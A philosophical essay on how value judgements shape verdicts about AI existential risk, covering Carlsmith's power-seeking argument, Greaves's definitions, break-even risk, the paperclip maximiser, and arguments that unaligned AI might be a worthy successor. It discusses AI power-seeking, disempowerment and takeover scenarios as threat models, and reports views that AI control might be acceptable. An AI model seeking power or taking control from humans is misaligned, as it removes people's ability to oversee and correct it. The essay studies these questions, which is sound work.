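# Judging the Outcomes of Transformative AI: Common Human Values and the Case For or Against AI Risk

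## How a forecast and a value judgement combine into a verdict of catastrophe

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI will destroy humanity or permanently destroy most of humanity's potential for a good future. Philosophers have written about it since the early 2000s, and several pioneers of AI research, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, have since voiced concern. The discussion is mostly about transformative AI, which changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, and in particular about superintelligence, which far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Alignment is the attempt to make an AI's goals match those of some person or group.

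A claim that AI threatens an existential catastrophe combines a forecast of what will happen with a value judgement about how bad that would be. Most of the literature is about the forecast, understandably, since few readers need persuading that it would be terrible if AI killed everyone. But writers also count as catastrophes some outcomes in which nobody dies, possibly including a peaceful and prosperous world that humans no longer run, and a minority deny that even extinction would be the worst outcome. Two people can therefore agree about everything AI will do and still disagree about whether it threatens a catastrophe.

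### The standard argument

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, set out what has become a leading version of the argument. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks which bring power (science, strategy, persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could gain from power over people. Each premise takes the earlier ones as given, and the percentages are Carlsmith's own degrees of belief. By 2070:

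1. It will become possible and affordable to build such systems (65%). *Forecast.*
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them (80%). *Forecast.*
3. It will be much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40%). *Forecast.*
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and between them cause more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%). *Forecast.*
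5. This power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%). *Forecast.*
6. This disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe (95%). *Value premise.*

The six probabilities multiply to about 5%. By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, and he warned that the product could range from about 1% to 40%, depending on whether the probabilities chosen for the premises are low or high. Disempowerment usually means that humans survive but permanently lose the power to decide how the world goes, though the fifth premise also covers an AI that takes power by killing everyone.

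The probabilities of the first five premises multiply to about 5.4%, and Carlsmith's 95% for premise 6, the value premise, hardly lowers that. Readers with other values can accept every forecast and still get a much lower result. Even odds on premise 6 give 2.7%, and one chance in ten gives about 0.5%. Carlsmith admits that he has not thought very much about this premise, and his discussion of it is short. The premise also depends partly on facts. He allows that the loss would be smaller if the systems in charge were conscious and happy, or partly aligned with human aims, and whether they would be is a factual question. Whether a world full of contented machines would make up for the end of human control is a question of value, which would remain even if the facts were settled.

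*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) lists three grounds on which a philosopher might reject the last premise, premise 6: that good lives for individuals who would otherwise never have existed do not make a world better, that our descendants might suffer, and that the beings who replaced us might be wiser and more numerous than we are. These grounds cannot simply be added together, because they come from opposed views of what matters. The appeal to numerous and wise successors assumes an impersonal view, on which the value of an outcome also counts lives that would otherwise never have existed. The denial that such lives improve the world belongs with the person-affecting view, on which an outcome is better or worse only if it is so for particular people, in practice those who exist or will exist anyway. Even on that view, disempowerment is objectionable if it harms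 the people alive when it happens. Thorstad disputes the forecasts rather than premise 6. He thinks nobody has shown that AI systems would pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity.

Carlsmith's premise covers only *unintentional* disempowerment, which systems outside our control impose on us. He thinks sharing power with AI might be the right path in the end if humans choose it knowingly. On this view, the same final state of the world could be a catastrophe or an achievement depending on how people arrived at it. That is itself a value judgement, and someone who cares only about how happy everyone ends up would not make it.

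Papers differ in where they place the value judgement. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) follows Carlsmith in treating permanent disempowerment as one claim and its catastrophic character as another. Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) reconstructs the argument in three steps: superhuman AI systems will probably have goals; the outcomes they want will probably be "about as bad as an empty universe by human lights"; and if most such systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad. The value judgement is in the second step, which explicitly judges outcomes by human standards. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, needs only two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. Both are worded as forecasts, but the second depends on a judgement about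 what counts as humanity's failure to survive. The paper includes three outcomes: extinction, a drastic fall in population over thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so complete that people can no longer make meaningful choices. It excludes AI systems that hold political control but leave people a good deal of freedom in their private lives. Rule by such systems therefore counts as survival in this paper, though it could count as a catastrophe under Carlsmith's premises. The paper presents its definition as a choice of terminology and invites readers to substitute their own. That is fair, but anyone who quotes its probability of doom should know that the figure leaves out this kind of rule.

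The word "misaligned" can carry a value judgement too. Among the definitions that Thorstad collects, the philosophers Richard Ngo and Adam Bales call an AI's goals misaligned when they are "undesirable from a human perspective", while Carlsmith applies the word to unintended behaviour that stems from problems with the system's objectives. If an AI acquired a goal that its makers never intended but that most people welcomed, the goal would not be misaligned by Ngo and Bales's definition, but the behaviour it produced would still be misaligned by Carlsmith's.

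The usual explanation of why a very intelligent machine might want something so bad is the orthogonality thesis. As the philosopher Nick Bostrom formulates it, intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so in principle almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. Carlsmith gives the example of a program built to lose at chess. Making the program more intelligent makes it better at losing, but doesn't lead it to see that winning, or reducing poverty, would be a worthier aim. The thesis is only about what is possible, so it doesn't imply that an AI's goals will be bad. The minds people actually build may still tend to have certain goals, perhaps because their makers train them to, a point Carlsmith credits to the philosopher David Chalmers. But if the thesis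 is right, we can't infer that a system will want what is right just because it understands far more than we do. Anyone who hopes to reject premise 6 on those grounds needs a further reason to expect understanding and good goals to go together.

### Definitions of existential catastrophe

Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in *Existential Risks* (2002), defining it as a risk where "an adverse outcome" would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His revised definition of 2013 refers to the premature extinction of such life or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defines an existential catastrophe more briefly as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential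 risks and existential catastrophes* sets these definitions side by side and warns against the common mistakes of confusing the risk (the chance of the event) with the catastrophe (the event itself) and of treating extinction as the only kind of existential catastrophe.

Each of the three definitions contains an evaluative word. The 2002 definition uses "adverse", the 2013 definition uses "desirable" (and arguably "premature"), and Ord's uses "potential", which sounds more factual than it is. Humanity has the potential for endless war, for example, but nobody would want to preserve that potential. One measure of potential that Ord considers is the value of the best future still open to us, which requires ranking futures.

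Bostrom acknowledged this from the start. One of his four classes of existential disaster, "shrieks", consists of futures that realise only a narrow band of what is possible and desirable, and he remarked that nobody can tell which futures are shrieks without first knowing what is desirable. He also noted that if it were better not to exist, as Schopenhauer held, human extinction should not count as a disaster. Conversely, he pointed out that if "desirable" has special reference to the people now alive, many of whom would like not to die, then even a smooth passage to a splendid future eighty years from now would be an existential disaster, since nearly all of them would be dead before it came. Bostrom left open whether "desirable" should have that meaning.

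Defining existential catastrophe as extinction would avoid evaluative words, but it would pick out the wrong outcomes. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, describes the Problem of Good Extinction, in which our descendants gradually evolve into a new and better species. *Homo sapiens* has then gone extinct, though nothing bad need have happened. A purely biological definition also leaves out a permanent world dictatorship, because the species survives. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, objects instead to Bostrom's threshold, which excludes genocide because it strikes one people and not the whole species. Bostrom does classify genocide as a "local" disaster, though he insists that calling a disaster endurable for humanity as a whole does not make it acceptable. His category covers only one kind of badness,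 so it is of little use to a judge who cares most about present atrocity.

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, goes through the options more systematically, and her main question is whether to speak of lost potential or of lost expected value. Expected value is an average over all the ways the future might go, with each future weighted by its probability. She tries three readings of "potential":

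- *The value of the best future that remains possible.* Imagine a world dictatorship, entrenched by advanced technology, with a 1% chance that someone will one day overthrow it. The best future is still possible, so on this reading the takeover destroyed no potential. That seems wrong.
- *The expected value of the future if humanity follows the best policy open to it.* This excludes too much, because many of the feared scenarios are catastrophes exactly because humanity will not be following anything like the best policy.
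- *Expected value without further conditions.* This works, she thinks, but then "loss of potential" and "loss of expected value" are two names for the same definition.

Put as a formula, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

E(V) − E(V | C) > α × [E(V) − E(V | X)].

V is the value of the future, E(V) is its expected value as things stand, and E(V | C) is its expected value given that C happens. X is the immediate and painless extinction of humanity, and α is a large fraction; Greaves mentions 90% and 50% as reasonable. C is an existential catastrophe if it would reduce expected value by most of the amount that immediate extinction would. Greaves refines "given that C happens" to count only what C causes. Otherwise, discovering a secret, permanent dictatorship would count as a catastrophe, even though the discovery didn't cause the dictatorship.

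One judge might value the future at 100 points more than extinction and think that an AI takeover would leave only 5 of those points. The loss is 95 points, so the takeover is an existential catastrophe on either threshold. If another judge thinks that the same takeover, with the same consequences, would leave 60 points, the loss is 40, and the takeover is not an existential catastrophe for that judge.

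The formula's first term, E(V), is a forecast as much as a valuation, so a person who expects the human future to go badly anyway has less expected value to lose. Carlsmith noticed that, oddly, a definition based on expectations could count bad news as an existential catastrophe, such as the discovery that the universe is much smaller than we thought. Greaves's refinement about causes is meant for cases of this sort. The formula also uses premature extinction as its benchmark, so, as Greaves concedes, it picks out very bad events only if premature extinction is very bad. If extinction would lose little value, even a small setback counts as an existential catastrophe, and a judge with that view needs a different benchmark.

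Greaves also points out that no definition removes disagreement about values. People who share a descriptive definition can agree on which events are existential catastrophes but disagree about how bad they are. If the definition is evaluative, they agree that any existential catastrophe is terrible but argue over which events qualify. She sees no clear advantage in either kind of definition. The literature on AI mostly uses evaluative definitions, so people who disagree about values tend to argue over whether some outcome "really" is an existential catastrophe.

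### The break-even risk

Carlsmith's argument yields a probability for one bad outcome. To decide whether to build the AI, a reader who grants all six premises still needs to assign a value to the good outcome that might happen instead and to the world without the AI.

Let G be the value of the good outcome, B the value of the bad one and S the value of the world without the AI, and suppose for now that G > S > B. Let r be the probability that building the AI leads to the bad outcome. The expected value of building is then

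(1 − r)G + rB = G − r(G − B).

Building is better than not building when this exceeds S, that is, when G − S > r(G − B). Dividing by G − B, which is positive, gives

r < (G − S)/(G − B).

The right-hand side is the break-even risk, the probability of the bad outcome at which building the AI and not building it are equally good. G − S is the gain if things go well, and S − B is the loss if they go badly. The break-even risk is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. It is 50% when the two are equal and one in eleven, or about 9%, when the loss is ten times the gain.

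Four hypothetical judges share a forecast of r = 20% and all value the present course of the world at S = 50.

| G | B | Expected value of building at r = 20% | Break-even risk | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 80 | 50% | Build |
| 55 | 0 | 44 | about 9% | Do not build |
| 100 | 80 | 96 | None: building wins at any risk | Build |
| 40 | 0 | 32 | None: building loses at any risk | Do not build |

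The judge with G = 100 and B = 0 thinks that the AI would bring enormous benefits and that the feared outcome is as bad as any outcome could be. This judge would build the AI at a 20% risk of that outcome, and even at a considerably higher one. The judge with G = 55 fears the same outcome equally but thinks the promised future would be only slightly better than the present. This judge would not build the AI, because a gain of five points does not justify a 20% risk of losing fifty.

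In the last two rows, the assumption that G > S > B fails. With B = 80, the outcome that everyone else calls a catastrophe is better than the present. Someone who thinks machines would make worthy successors to humanity might hold such values, and so might someone who would be content under a benevolent AI government. The formula gives 250%, which no probability can reach, so no level of risk counts against building the AI, though this judge would still prefer the good outcome (100) to the bad one (80). With G = 40, even the promised outcome is worse than the present. Someone who thinks a life without necessary work would be empty might hold these values. The formula gives −25%, so the AI would not be worth building even if its engineers could guarantee that nothing would go wrong.

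Carlsmith's 5% includes the chance that such AI never becomes feasible. His probabilities for the last four premises are conditional on the systems being feasible and on people having strong incentives to build them. Those four multiply to about 10%, the closest figure in his report to r. That is far below the first judge's limit of 50% and just above the second judge's limit of 9%. The first judge would still build if the figure were four times as high, but the second should not feel sure whether to build, because Carlsmith says his estimates are unstable.

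Multiplying every value by the same positive number does not change the limit, because the number cancels in the fraction. Adding the same number to every value does not change it either, because the number cancels in the subtractions. If the first judge triples all the scores and adds 50, they become 350, 200 and 50, and the limit is 150/300, which is still 50%. So nobody has to say what a score of zero means. Greaves likewise observes that, because her definition treats the value of humanity's future as a difference in value between two outcomes, we can talk about losing a fraction of it without a privileged zero point.

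The formula leaves several things out. It has only two outcomes when there are many, though B can stand for an average over the bad ones. It treats S as fixed, but the world without AI could also go well or badly, and that has to be forecast too. It compares building AI with never building it, and omits the option of waiting a decade. It also counts only expected outcomes, so a person who thinks it wrong to gamble with other people's lives without their consent may refuse to build even when the formula favours building.

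### Four readings of "common human values"

The obvious way to choose between the four judges is to ask which of them has common human values, those that nearly everyone holds. Grace's phrase "by human lights" suggests this standard, and so does Bostrom's "desirable" on a natural reading. But "common human values" can mean at least four things, which can lead to different verdicts on the same outcome.

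"Common human values" can mean what nearly everyone now wants, such as to stay alive and out of pain, and for their children to do the same. This standard gives a clear answer about outcomes that threaten these things, but not about outcomes where people's wants differ. It is also unclear how relevant people's present wants are to outcomes that few people have thought about, such as a world where machines are the only minds left.

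It can mean what a majority would vote for. A vote can produce an answer where consensus cannot, but the four judges above would split two against two, and a vote doesn't measure how strongly people feel. Adding up everyone's scores would reflect strength of feeling, but the total depends on the scale used for each judge, even though rescaling a judge's scores doesn't change that judge's own verdict. At r = 20%, the judge with G = 100 gains 30 points from building and the judge with G = 55 loses 6, so together they favour it by 24. If the second judge's values are written on a scale ten times as large, that loss becomes 60 and together they are against building by 30, although nothing about either person has changed. Adding up values across people therefore requires a further value judgement about how much a point on one person's scale is worth on another's.

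A more demanding reading of "human values" is what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, proposed that an AI should act on what humans would jointly want under such conditions, and called this coherent extrapolated volition. The proposal corrects for ignorance and haste, but reflection may not bring people to agree. Grace argues that humans would probably still differ somewhat in their values after any amount of reflection, so "human values" covers a range. Even one person, she adds, could end up at different places in that range depending on fairly arbitrary features of how they reflected. She concludes that if an AI's values fell within the range, a future under its rule should be no worse in expectation, judged by your values, than one in the hands of other humans. How reassuring this is depends on what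 one thinks of other people's values, and she allows that some may find even a future shaped by other humans a great loss compared with one they shaped themselves.

Finally, the phrase can mean what is good regardless of what people want. This presupposes moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. "Common" then means that the standard applies to everyone, whether or not anyone accepts it. This reading can give a different verdict from the others, as Ord's category of "desired dystopia", quoted by Convergence Analysis, shows. His examples include a world that forever fails to recognise some grave injustice, and one where people deliberately replace themselves with machines incapable of feeling, not realising how much less valuable the machines are. The people in the second example want the replacement and would vote for it. They might reject it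 on reflection if they had not known that the machines cannot feel. But if they knew this, thought it over for a century, and still preferred the machines, only someone who holds that the replacement is bad regardless of anyone's preferences could still call it a catastrophe by a standard common to all humans. Surveys could not show whether that person was right.

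## Extinction caused by an AI whose goals nobody shares

Suppose a superintelligence kills everyone on Earth and then turns the planet, and eventually other planets and stars, into paperclips. Writers on AI risk use this "paperclip maximiser" to stand for any AI whose final goal no human shares. Values that nearly everyone holds are enough to condemn this outcome, because it lacks most of what people might disagree about: no group of humans wins, nobody lives on in comfort under machine rule, and in the usual version nothing remains that could enjoy the result.

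People who agree that this outcome would be terrible give different reasons. Those reasons determine how much worse it would be than a disaster with survivors, and whether it would still be bad if the deaths were painless, if people had chosen to die out, or if the machines were happy.

### Why extinction would be bad

In 2025 the philosopher Émile P. Torres sorted these reasons by applying a general account of the ethics of human extinction to superintelligence. Torres imagines a system that thinks millions of times faster than we do, so that a person reaching over to unplug it would seem to it to take centuries. The system works out a physics that humans could never understand, uses it to kill everyone over a week, and harvests the atoms in their bodies. Torres doubts this will happen and asks only how we should judge it if it did.

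Nearly everyone accepts what Torres calls the consensus view, that human extinction would be bad at least insofar as it caused suffering or involuntary premature death. People who accept this view can still disagree about what else would be bad, so Torres separates *going extinct*, which is a process, from *being extinct*, the condition that follows. The distinction resembles the one between dying and being dead. Someone can fear a painful death but not the thought of no longer existing, or dread both.

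On the **equivalence view**, extinction is bad only to the extent that the process of going extinct is bad. On the **further-loss view**, being extinct is also bad because of everything that will never happen. On the **pro-extinctionist view**, being extinct is better than continuing to exist, although most people who hold this view also accept the consensus view and reject any method that would hurt people or shorten their lives. Torres holds the equivalence view, with some qualifications.

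The three positions lead to different verdicts depending on how the AI causes extinction. It might attack with drones and engineered pathogens while disabling farms and power grids. It might kill everyone instantly, without pain or warning. Or it might persuade everyone that having children is wrong, so that humanity dies out over about 120 years.

| | Violent extinction | Instant, painless extinction | Voluntary childlessness |
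|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence view | Very bad, because of the suffering and early deaths | Very bad if death harms the person who dies; otherwise not bad | Not bad |
| Further-loss view | Very bad, and worse still because of the losses that follow | Very bad, because the same losses follow | Still very bad, though perhaps less so |
| Pro-extinctionist view | A very bad way to reach a better state | Objectionable if it cuts lives short, though the resulting state is better | Good |

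An equivalence theorist's judgment of the painless case depends on whether death itself harms the person who dies. Epicurus argued that it cannot, because when death comes we no longer exist. An equivalence theorist who agrees with him has little reason to object to an AI that kills everyone instantly. Most people think that a painless murder still deprives the victim of the years ahead, and an equivalence theorist who shares that view will condemn the painless case almost as strongly as the violent one.

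The voluntary case depends on how the AI persuades people. Torres supposes that it uses good philosophical arguments and that nobody acts under coercion. A superintelligence that was very good at manipulation might get the same result with bad arguments, and then it is doubtful whether people chose extinction at all. If they did choose it freely, there is sharp disagreement about whether they acted wrongly. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, saw nothing wrong with individual celibacy but thought that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Antinatalists, who think it wrong to bring people into existence, hold the opposite. According to Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, their position obliges people to choose extinction even if the additional people would have been happy and would have made nobody else worse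 off. David Benatar, the best-known antinatalist, bases this position on a claimed asymmetry between pleasure and pain.

Further-loss theorists disagree about what the loss consists of. Some utilitarians count the happy lives that will never begin. Transhumanists, who want to use technology to transform human nature, mourn the immortal and far more intelligent beings we might have become. Others point to unfinished projects such as world peace or a complete theory of the universe, or to the disappearance of what may be the only creatures able to act on moral reasons. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler observes that valuing something partly means wanting it to last, and that friendship, singing and jokes all end when we do. A paperclip maximiser would cause some of these losses more fully than others. It might well complete the theory of the universe, since good physics would help it make paperclips,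 but everyone who had wanted to know the answer would be gone.

The reasons for pro-extinctionism mostly don't apply to the paperclip case. Those who want humanity gone for the sake of other species gain nothing from an AI that dismantles the biosphere for its metal. This is true even of the Gaia Liberation Front, a fringe group that calls for killing all humans to save the planet. Pessimists who want an end to suffering would have to hope that none of the machines could suffer. If pain were an efficient way to steer the AI's worker robots, an AI indifferent to suffering might create a great deal of it. Eduard von Hartmann, a nineteenth-century German philosopher, is perhaps the pessimist who comes closest to approving, because he hoped that science would one day find a way to end all life in the universe. That hope is very unusual, so the paperclip case comes about as close as any outcome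 can to being condemned by everyone.

### How much worse than a catastrophe with survivors?

People who agree that extinction would be bad can still disagree about a comparison the philosopher Derek Parfit made at the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Derek Parfit* lists the three outcomes he compared as peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought that most people see the greater difference between peace and 99% dead, but he argued that the difference between 99% and 100% dead is far greater. Psychologists have since tested whether people judge as he supposed.

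Of the 8 billion people alive, the war with survivors kills 7.92 billion, and killing the survivors as well adds 80 million deaths. If only deaths count, the difference between peace and 99% dead is 99 times as large as the difference between 99% dead and extinction. An equivalence theorist will hold roughly this view. The last 1% might count for somewhat more than its share, because people who knew that everyone was about to die could not take comfort in others living on. Mary Shelley described this despair in her novel *The Last Man* (1826). But people would have no time to feel it if an AI killed them without warning.

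A further-loss theorist may also count the people who would have lived later. The astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that 500 trillion more people could live on Earth if humanity lasted another 10 million years, with a stable population and lifetimes of a hundred years. If a life that never begins counts as much as a death today, the step from 99% to 100% is about 63,000 times as large as the step from peace to 99%. If it counts for only one ten-thousandth as much, the lost future is equivalent to 50 billion deaths, and Parfit is still right. So on Sagan's figures, giving lives that never begin almost any weight is enough to make Parfit right. Those figures are a forecast, which assumes that the survivors of the war would rebuild and that humanity would last for ages afterwards. For the value to be positive, life would also have to be good on the whole.

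According to the Forum's entry, everyone agrees that killing 100% of humanity is worse than killing 99%. Pro-extinctionists may be an exception. They regret the extra 80 million deaths but also see the end of human misery as an improvement, and some of them could think it outweighs those deaths.

After the war that kills everyone in Parfit's comparison, another intelligent species might evolve on Earth, and any civilisations around other stars would carry on. A paperclip AI that spreads through the galaxy in search of metal could prevent both. A further-loss theorist who cares about intelligent life in general should therefore consider this worse than the war. An equivalence theorist concerned only with human deaths would consider the two equally bad if the deaths were equally painful.

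This also affects the break-even risk (the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss). Consider a further-loss theorist who thinks that humanity has a splendid long future even without AI. On a scale where extinction is 0 and the best AI outcome is 100, this judge might put the world without AI at 90, which gives a limit of 10%. An equivalence theorist who looks only at the lives of people now living, and expects AI to double their value, would put the world without AI at 50 and accept a risk of up to 50%. Both would call the paperclip world a catastrophe, and at a risk of 20% only one of them would refuse to build the AI. (The numbers are illustrative, and a further-loss theorist who expected civilisation to collapse without AI would have a higher limit.)

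### Whether it is prejudice to call a paperclip world worthless

So far we have given the paperclips themselves no value. An objector might reply that they only seem worthless from our point of view. The AI wants paperclips as we want friendship and music, and if we call its world worthless, perhaps we are like colonists who saw no value in any way of life but their own.

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky (2009) attributes this objection to an imagined critic, who calls him a bigot for wanting to bind the future to human values. He replies that he would be delighted by a galactic civilisation of beings whose pleasures and aims he could never understand, and he thinks the future will look like this if things go well. But he thinks we will get such a future only if whatever shapes it has inherited human morality in detail, including the ways humans revise their morality. Otherwise, he expects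 a future with almost nothing of worth.

His argument proceeds by taking away one component of human value at a time:

- *Boredom.* An AI has nearly all our values but does not mind repetition. It finds a single excellent experience and replays it until the end of time.
- *Contact with reality.* An AI values the feelings that humans enjoy but not the things those feelings are about. It feels that it has made a great discovery or helped a friend, and has done neither.
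- *Experience itself.* An AI values everything we value except conscious experience. It makes real discoveries, and nobody is there to savour them. Yudkowsky admits he is unsure whether this is possible.

He claims that there is more than one value whose omission alone would be fatal, though not that this is true of every value. He does not expect a superintelligence to notice the mistake and correct it, because the omission would not be a mistake by its own goals. He thinks that boredom, which makes humans want novelty for its own sake, is a peculiarity of our evolution. Any mind has to try new things to find better options, but an efficient maximiser would explore only for as long as exploring was useful, and then repeat the best option it had found.

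Whether this shows that value is fragile depends on how its components combine. Suppose there are ten components, each scored from 0 to 1, and a future scores 1 on nine and 0 on the tenth. It keeps nine tenths of the possible value if we add the scores, but none if we multiply them. Yudkowsky's claim requires something like multiplication for at least a few components, and that is a value premise. A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasant experience is good, would reject it in two of Yudkowsky's three examples, because the endlessly repeated experience might be close to ideal and the feeling of helping a friend is as good without the friend. The third example, the mind without experience, is much more widely persuasive and is the closest to the usual picture of a paperclip maximiser.

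The LessWrong post *On the fragility of values* argues that values are fragile only in their initial definition and fairly robust after that. Let U measure everything we value, and let W score some other goal between 0 and 1. An AI that maximises U + W will choose a world that scores at least as high on that sum as our favourite world. Since W adds at most one point, the chosen world is at most one point worse than our favourite by U. If one point is small on the scale of U, the result is good. Giving an AI a mild preference for paperclips on top of all our values would therefore do little harm. Leaving out one of our values could do enormous harm, and a paperclip maximiser leaves out all of them.

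One reply to the post is that something can be plentiful without anyone trying to maximise it, as carbon dioxide is today, so happy minds might be a by-product of making paperclips. This is possible, but the amount of happiness would depend on what happened to be useful for making paperclips. Carbon dioxide is plentiful because burning fuel is a cheap source of energy. We would need a similar reason to expect manufacturing to produce a lot of happiness.

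Yudkowsky also answers the charge of prejudice by arguing that critics who welcome all kinds of minds are themselves expressing a value, one that evolution and history happened to give to some humans and that a paperclip maximiser lacks. We need some standard to say that the future should improve on us, and we have only our own. That is true, but a racist's standards are also his own, so it doesn't fully answer the objection. The better answer is that a standard can come from humans without favouring them. Someone who values happiness wherever it occurs can condemn the paperclip world without mentioning our species.

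Yudkowsky and Soares give an answer of this kind in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They call their values cosmopolitan and say that they care about minds of every sort, including minds made of transistors with values nothing like ours. They want humanity to build superintelligence one day, but they expect that one built in the near future would produce a world that is horrifying even by their cosmopolitan values, because it might not be conscious and, if it were, would probably not want to fill the universe with flourishing minds. In their view, most possible minds are not cosmopolitan, and a mind that cares only about its own project will take all the resources it can reach and leave no room for anyone else's. They compare this to the paradox of tolerance, because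 people who want a varied future cannot hand it to something that will use its power to make everything the same.

Soares illustrates the point with a parable. An engineer is not worried about AI, because its goals will surely be complex and he values complexity. The AI then burns every human for fuel, and later the young civilisations of other planets. It fills the galaxies with puppet shows in which no two puppets speak the same words. The shows are extremely complex, but they have no audience, and the AI never feels anything. The parable is effective against the view that complex goals are enough to make a future good, but it doesn't address the view that the AI will be conscious and enjoy its work, because Soares stipulates that it has no feelings.

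### When an unaligned AI would be morally valuable

Matthew Barnett considers that possibility in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, where "unaligned" means not sharing human preferences. He sees no contradiction in a civilisation of conscious paperclip maximisers who get satisfaction from every new paperclip. People already get satisfaction from goals that seem arbitrary to others, such as owning a luxury wristwatch, and a utilitarian counts that satisfaction whether or not the watch matters. Barnett also thinks such minds may well be conscious. Octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious, but their last common ancestor was a primitive worm that lived more than 530 million years ago, so consciousness has arguably evolved more than once. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* he concludes that unaligned AIs will probably deserve life and liberty no less than we do.

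Parfit's comparison is weaker when used against AI, because an asteroid that killed everyone would leave an empty planet, whereas an unaligned AI would probably go on to build its own civilisation. For a utilitarian, the loss is then the difference in happiness between a human civilisation and an AI one, and Barnett thinks it is unclear which would contain more. Because few humans are utilitarians, he expects people with aligned AI to spend most of their wealth on themselves and their families. He therefore expects that conscious machines would exist mainly where they were economically useful, much as they would under unaligned AI.

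Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, asked in 2018 when an unaligned AI would be morally valuable. A later commentary, *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI*, describes his question as whether such an AI could be valuable "by its own and even by our lights". An AI can easily be valuable by its own lights, since any paperclip maximiser that makes enough paperclips meets that test, whether or not it is conscious. Christiano is interested in whether we should be happy for an unaligned AI to flourish on its own terms.

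Christiano warns against confusing whether an AI's welfare matters with whether it would be good for the AI to get what it wants. Compassionate people may argue correctly that we shouldn't mistreat a conscious AI, then go on to accept whatever it chooses to do with the universe. He thinks what the AI wants matters much more for the long-run future. People who imagine AIs as our children picture them spreading through space and making strange art, but he finds it just as realistic that an automated PepsiCo would spread through space and maximise something like profit. He adds that companies will be able to design AIs to seem sympathetic, so our sympathy may be a poor guide.

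Barnett replies that an automated PepsiCo could be conscious too. He is right, but that doesn't determine how much happiness there would be. A maximiser that cares only about paperclips has no reason to create more minds, or happier ones, than the work requires. A utilitarian should expect far more happiness in a world whose rulers wanted happy minds than in the maximiser's world. Barnett's stronger point is that human rulers might not want happy minds either.

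Christiano calls an AI a "good successor" if he would rather hand it the universe than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction scores 0 and aligned AI scores 100, the gamble scores 90, so a good successor must score more than 90. He thinks at least some unaligned AIs would qualify. His main example is a civilisation that evolves inside a computer simulation of Earth. We would test whether its members were kind, and in particular whether they would hand control to a civilisation *they* had simulated rather than risk extinction. A paperclip maximiser would fail this test, but if the simulated civilisation passed, we would give it control. If every kind civilisation did this, each would give up its own world and receive another, and all of them would avoid the gamble. Christiano admits that the scheme is hopelessly impractical and even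 insane, but he uses it to show that a mind can be worth handing the universe to without sharing our preferences, for instance because it would treat us as we treat it.

Christiano guessed that the flourishing of unaligned AIs in general would recover about 25% of the expected value lost by building them instead of aligned ones, though he said more thought might move the figure to 0% or above 90%. If we take the aligned future as the baseline, an unaligned AI that recovers 25% destroys 75% of the value that extinction would destroy. That loss is an existential catastrophe on Greaves's 50% threshold but not on her 90% threshold.

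Some contributors to the Effective Altruism Forum think we have no good reason to be confident that AI control would be bad. Most of us would rather lose a random species than humanity, partly because humans are better able to improve the future. By the same reasoning, they suggest, a more intelligent agent might improve it even more. In their view, we should want AI to promote what is good from an impartial point of view, and even a universe of paperclips might be good if the AI greatly enjoyed making them. One answer is that human values, for all their faults, include some concern for others, which a goal picked at random would almost certainly lack.

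Barnett would object that nobody will pick an AI's goal at random. Developers train AI systems largely on human writing, so he expects their preferences to resemble ours in part. This may be a good reason to think that present methods are unlikely to produce a paperclip maximiser, and hence that the average unaligned AI would be less bad than the example suggests. But it doesn't show that a paperclip maximiser would be any less bad if someone did build one. Barnett also concedes that an AI could learn human concepts without acquiring human preferences.

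We can also be unsure how good AI control would be and still care whether we allow it. Christiano is very unsure about the value of unaligned AI, but he still strongly prefers to build aligned AI, because people who keep control can think for longer and hand it over later if that seems right. Handing it over now may be irreversible. The Forum argument leads to a similar conclusion, because aligning an AI with impartial value would be harder than aligning it with human preferences, so we would need more time.

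### If only present people count

Much of this dispute becomes irrelevant on a person-affecting view that counts only people alive today. The 500 trillion people who might have lived later do not count. The happiness of the machines does not count either, since they do not exist yet, so it no longer matters whether a paperclip world is as good as a human one. On this view, voluntary extinction is acceptable as long as the last generations do not suffer for it.

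Human extinction would mean pain, fear and death for 8 billion people, and the loss of the years they would have had. Yudkowsky and Soares call the killing a tragedy in its own right, whatever the AI goes on to build, and people can agree without deciding what those creations are worth. This objection is hard to dismiss as prejudice against AI, because even someone who thinks the AI's satisfaction matters as much as ours can object to its killing everyone to get it.

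Present people also have hopes for what happens after they die. They want their grandchildren to live, their languages to survive and their work to be of some use. If it is bad for people when such hopes fail, some of what further-loss theorists care about is also a loss to those now living. How much depends on whether an event after your death can be bad for you, which it can't if only experiences matter. A slightly broader person-affecting view, which counts everyone who will exist whatever we decide, includes still more of what these theorists care about. It counts the children whose births do not depend on whether we build the AI, and any inhabitants of other planets whom an expanding AI would kill.

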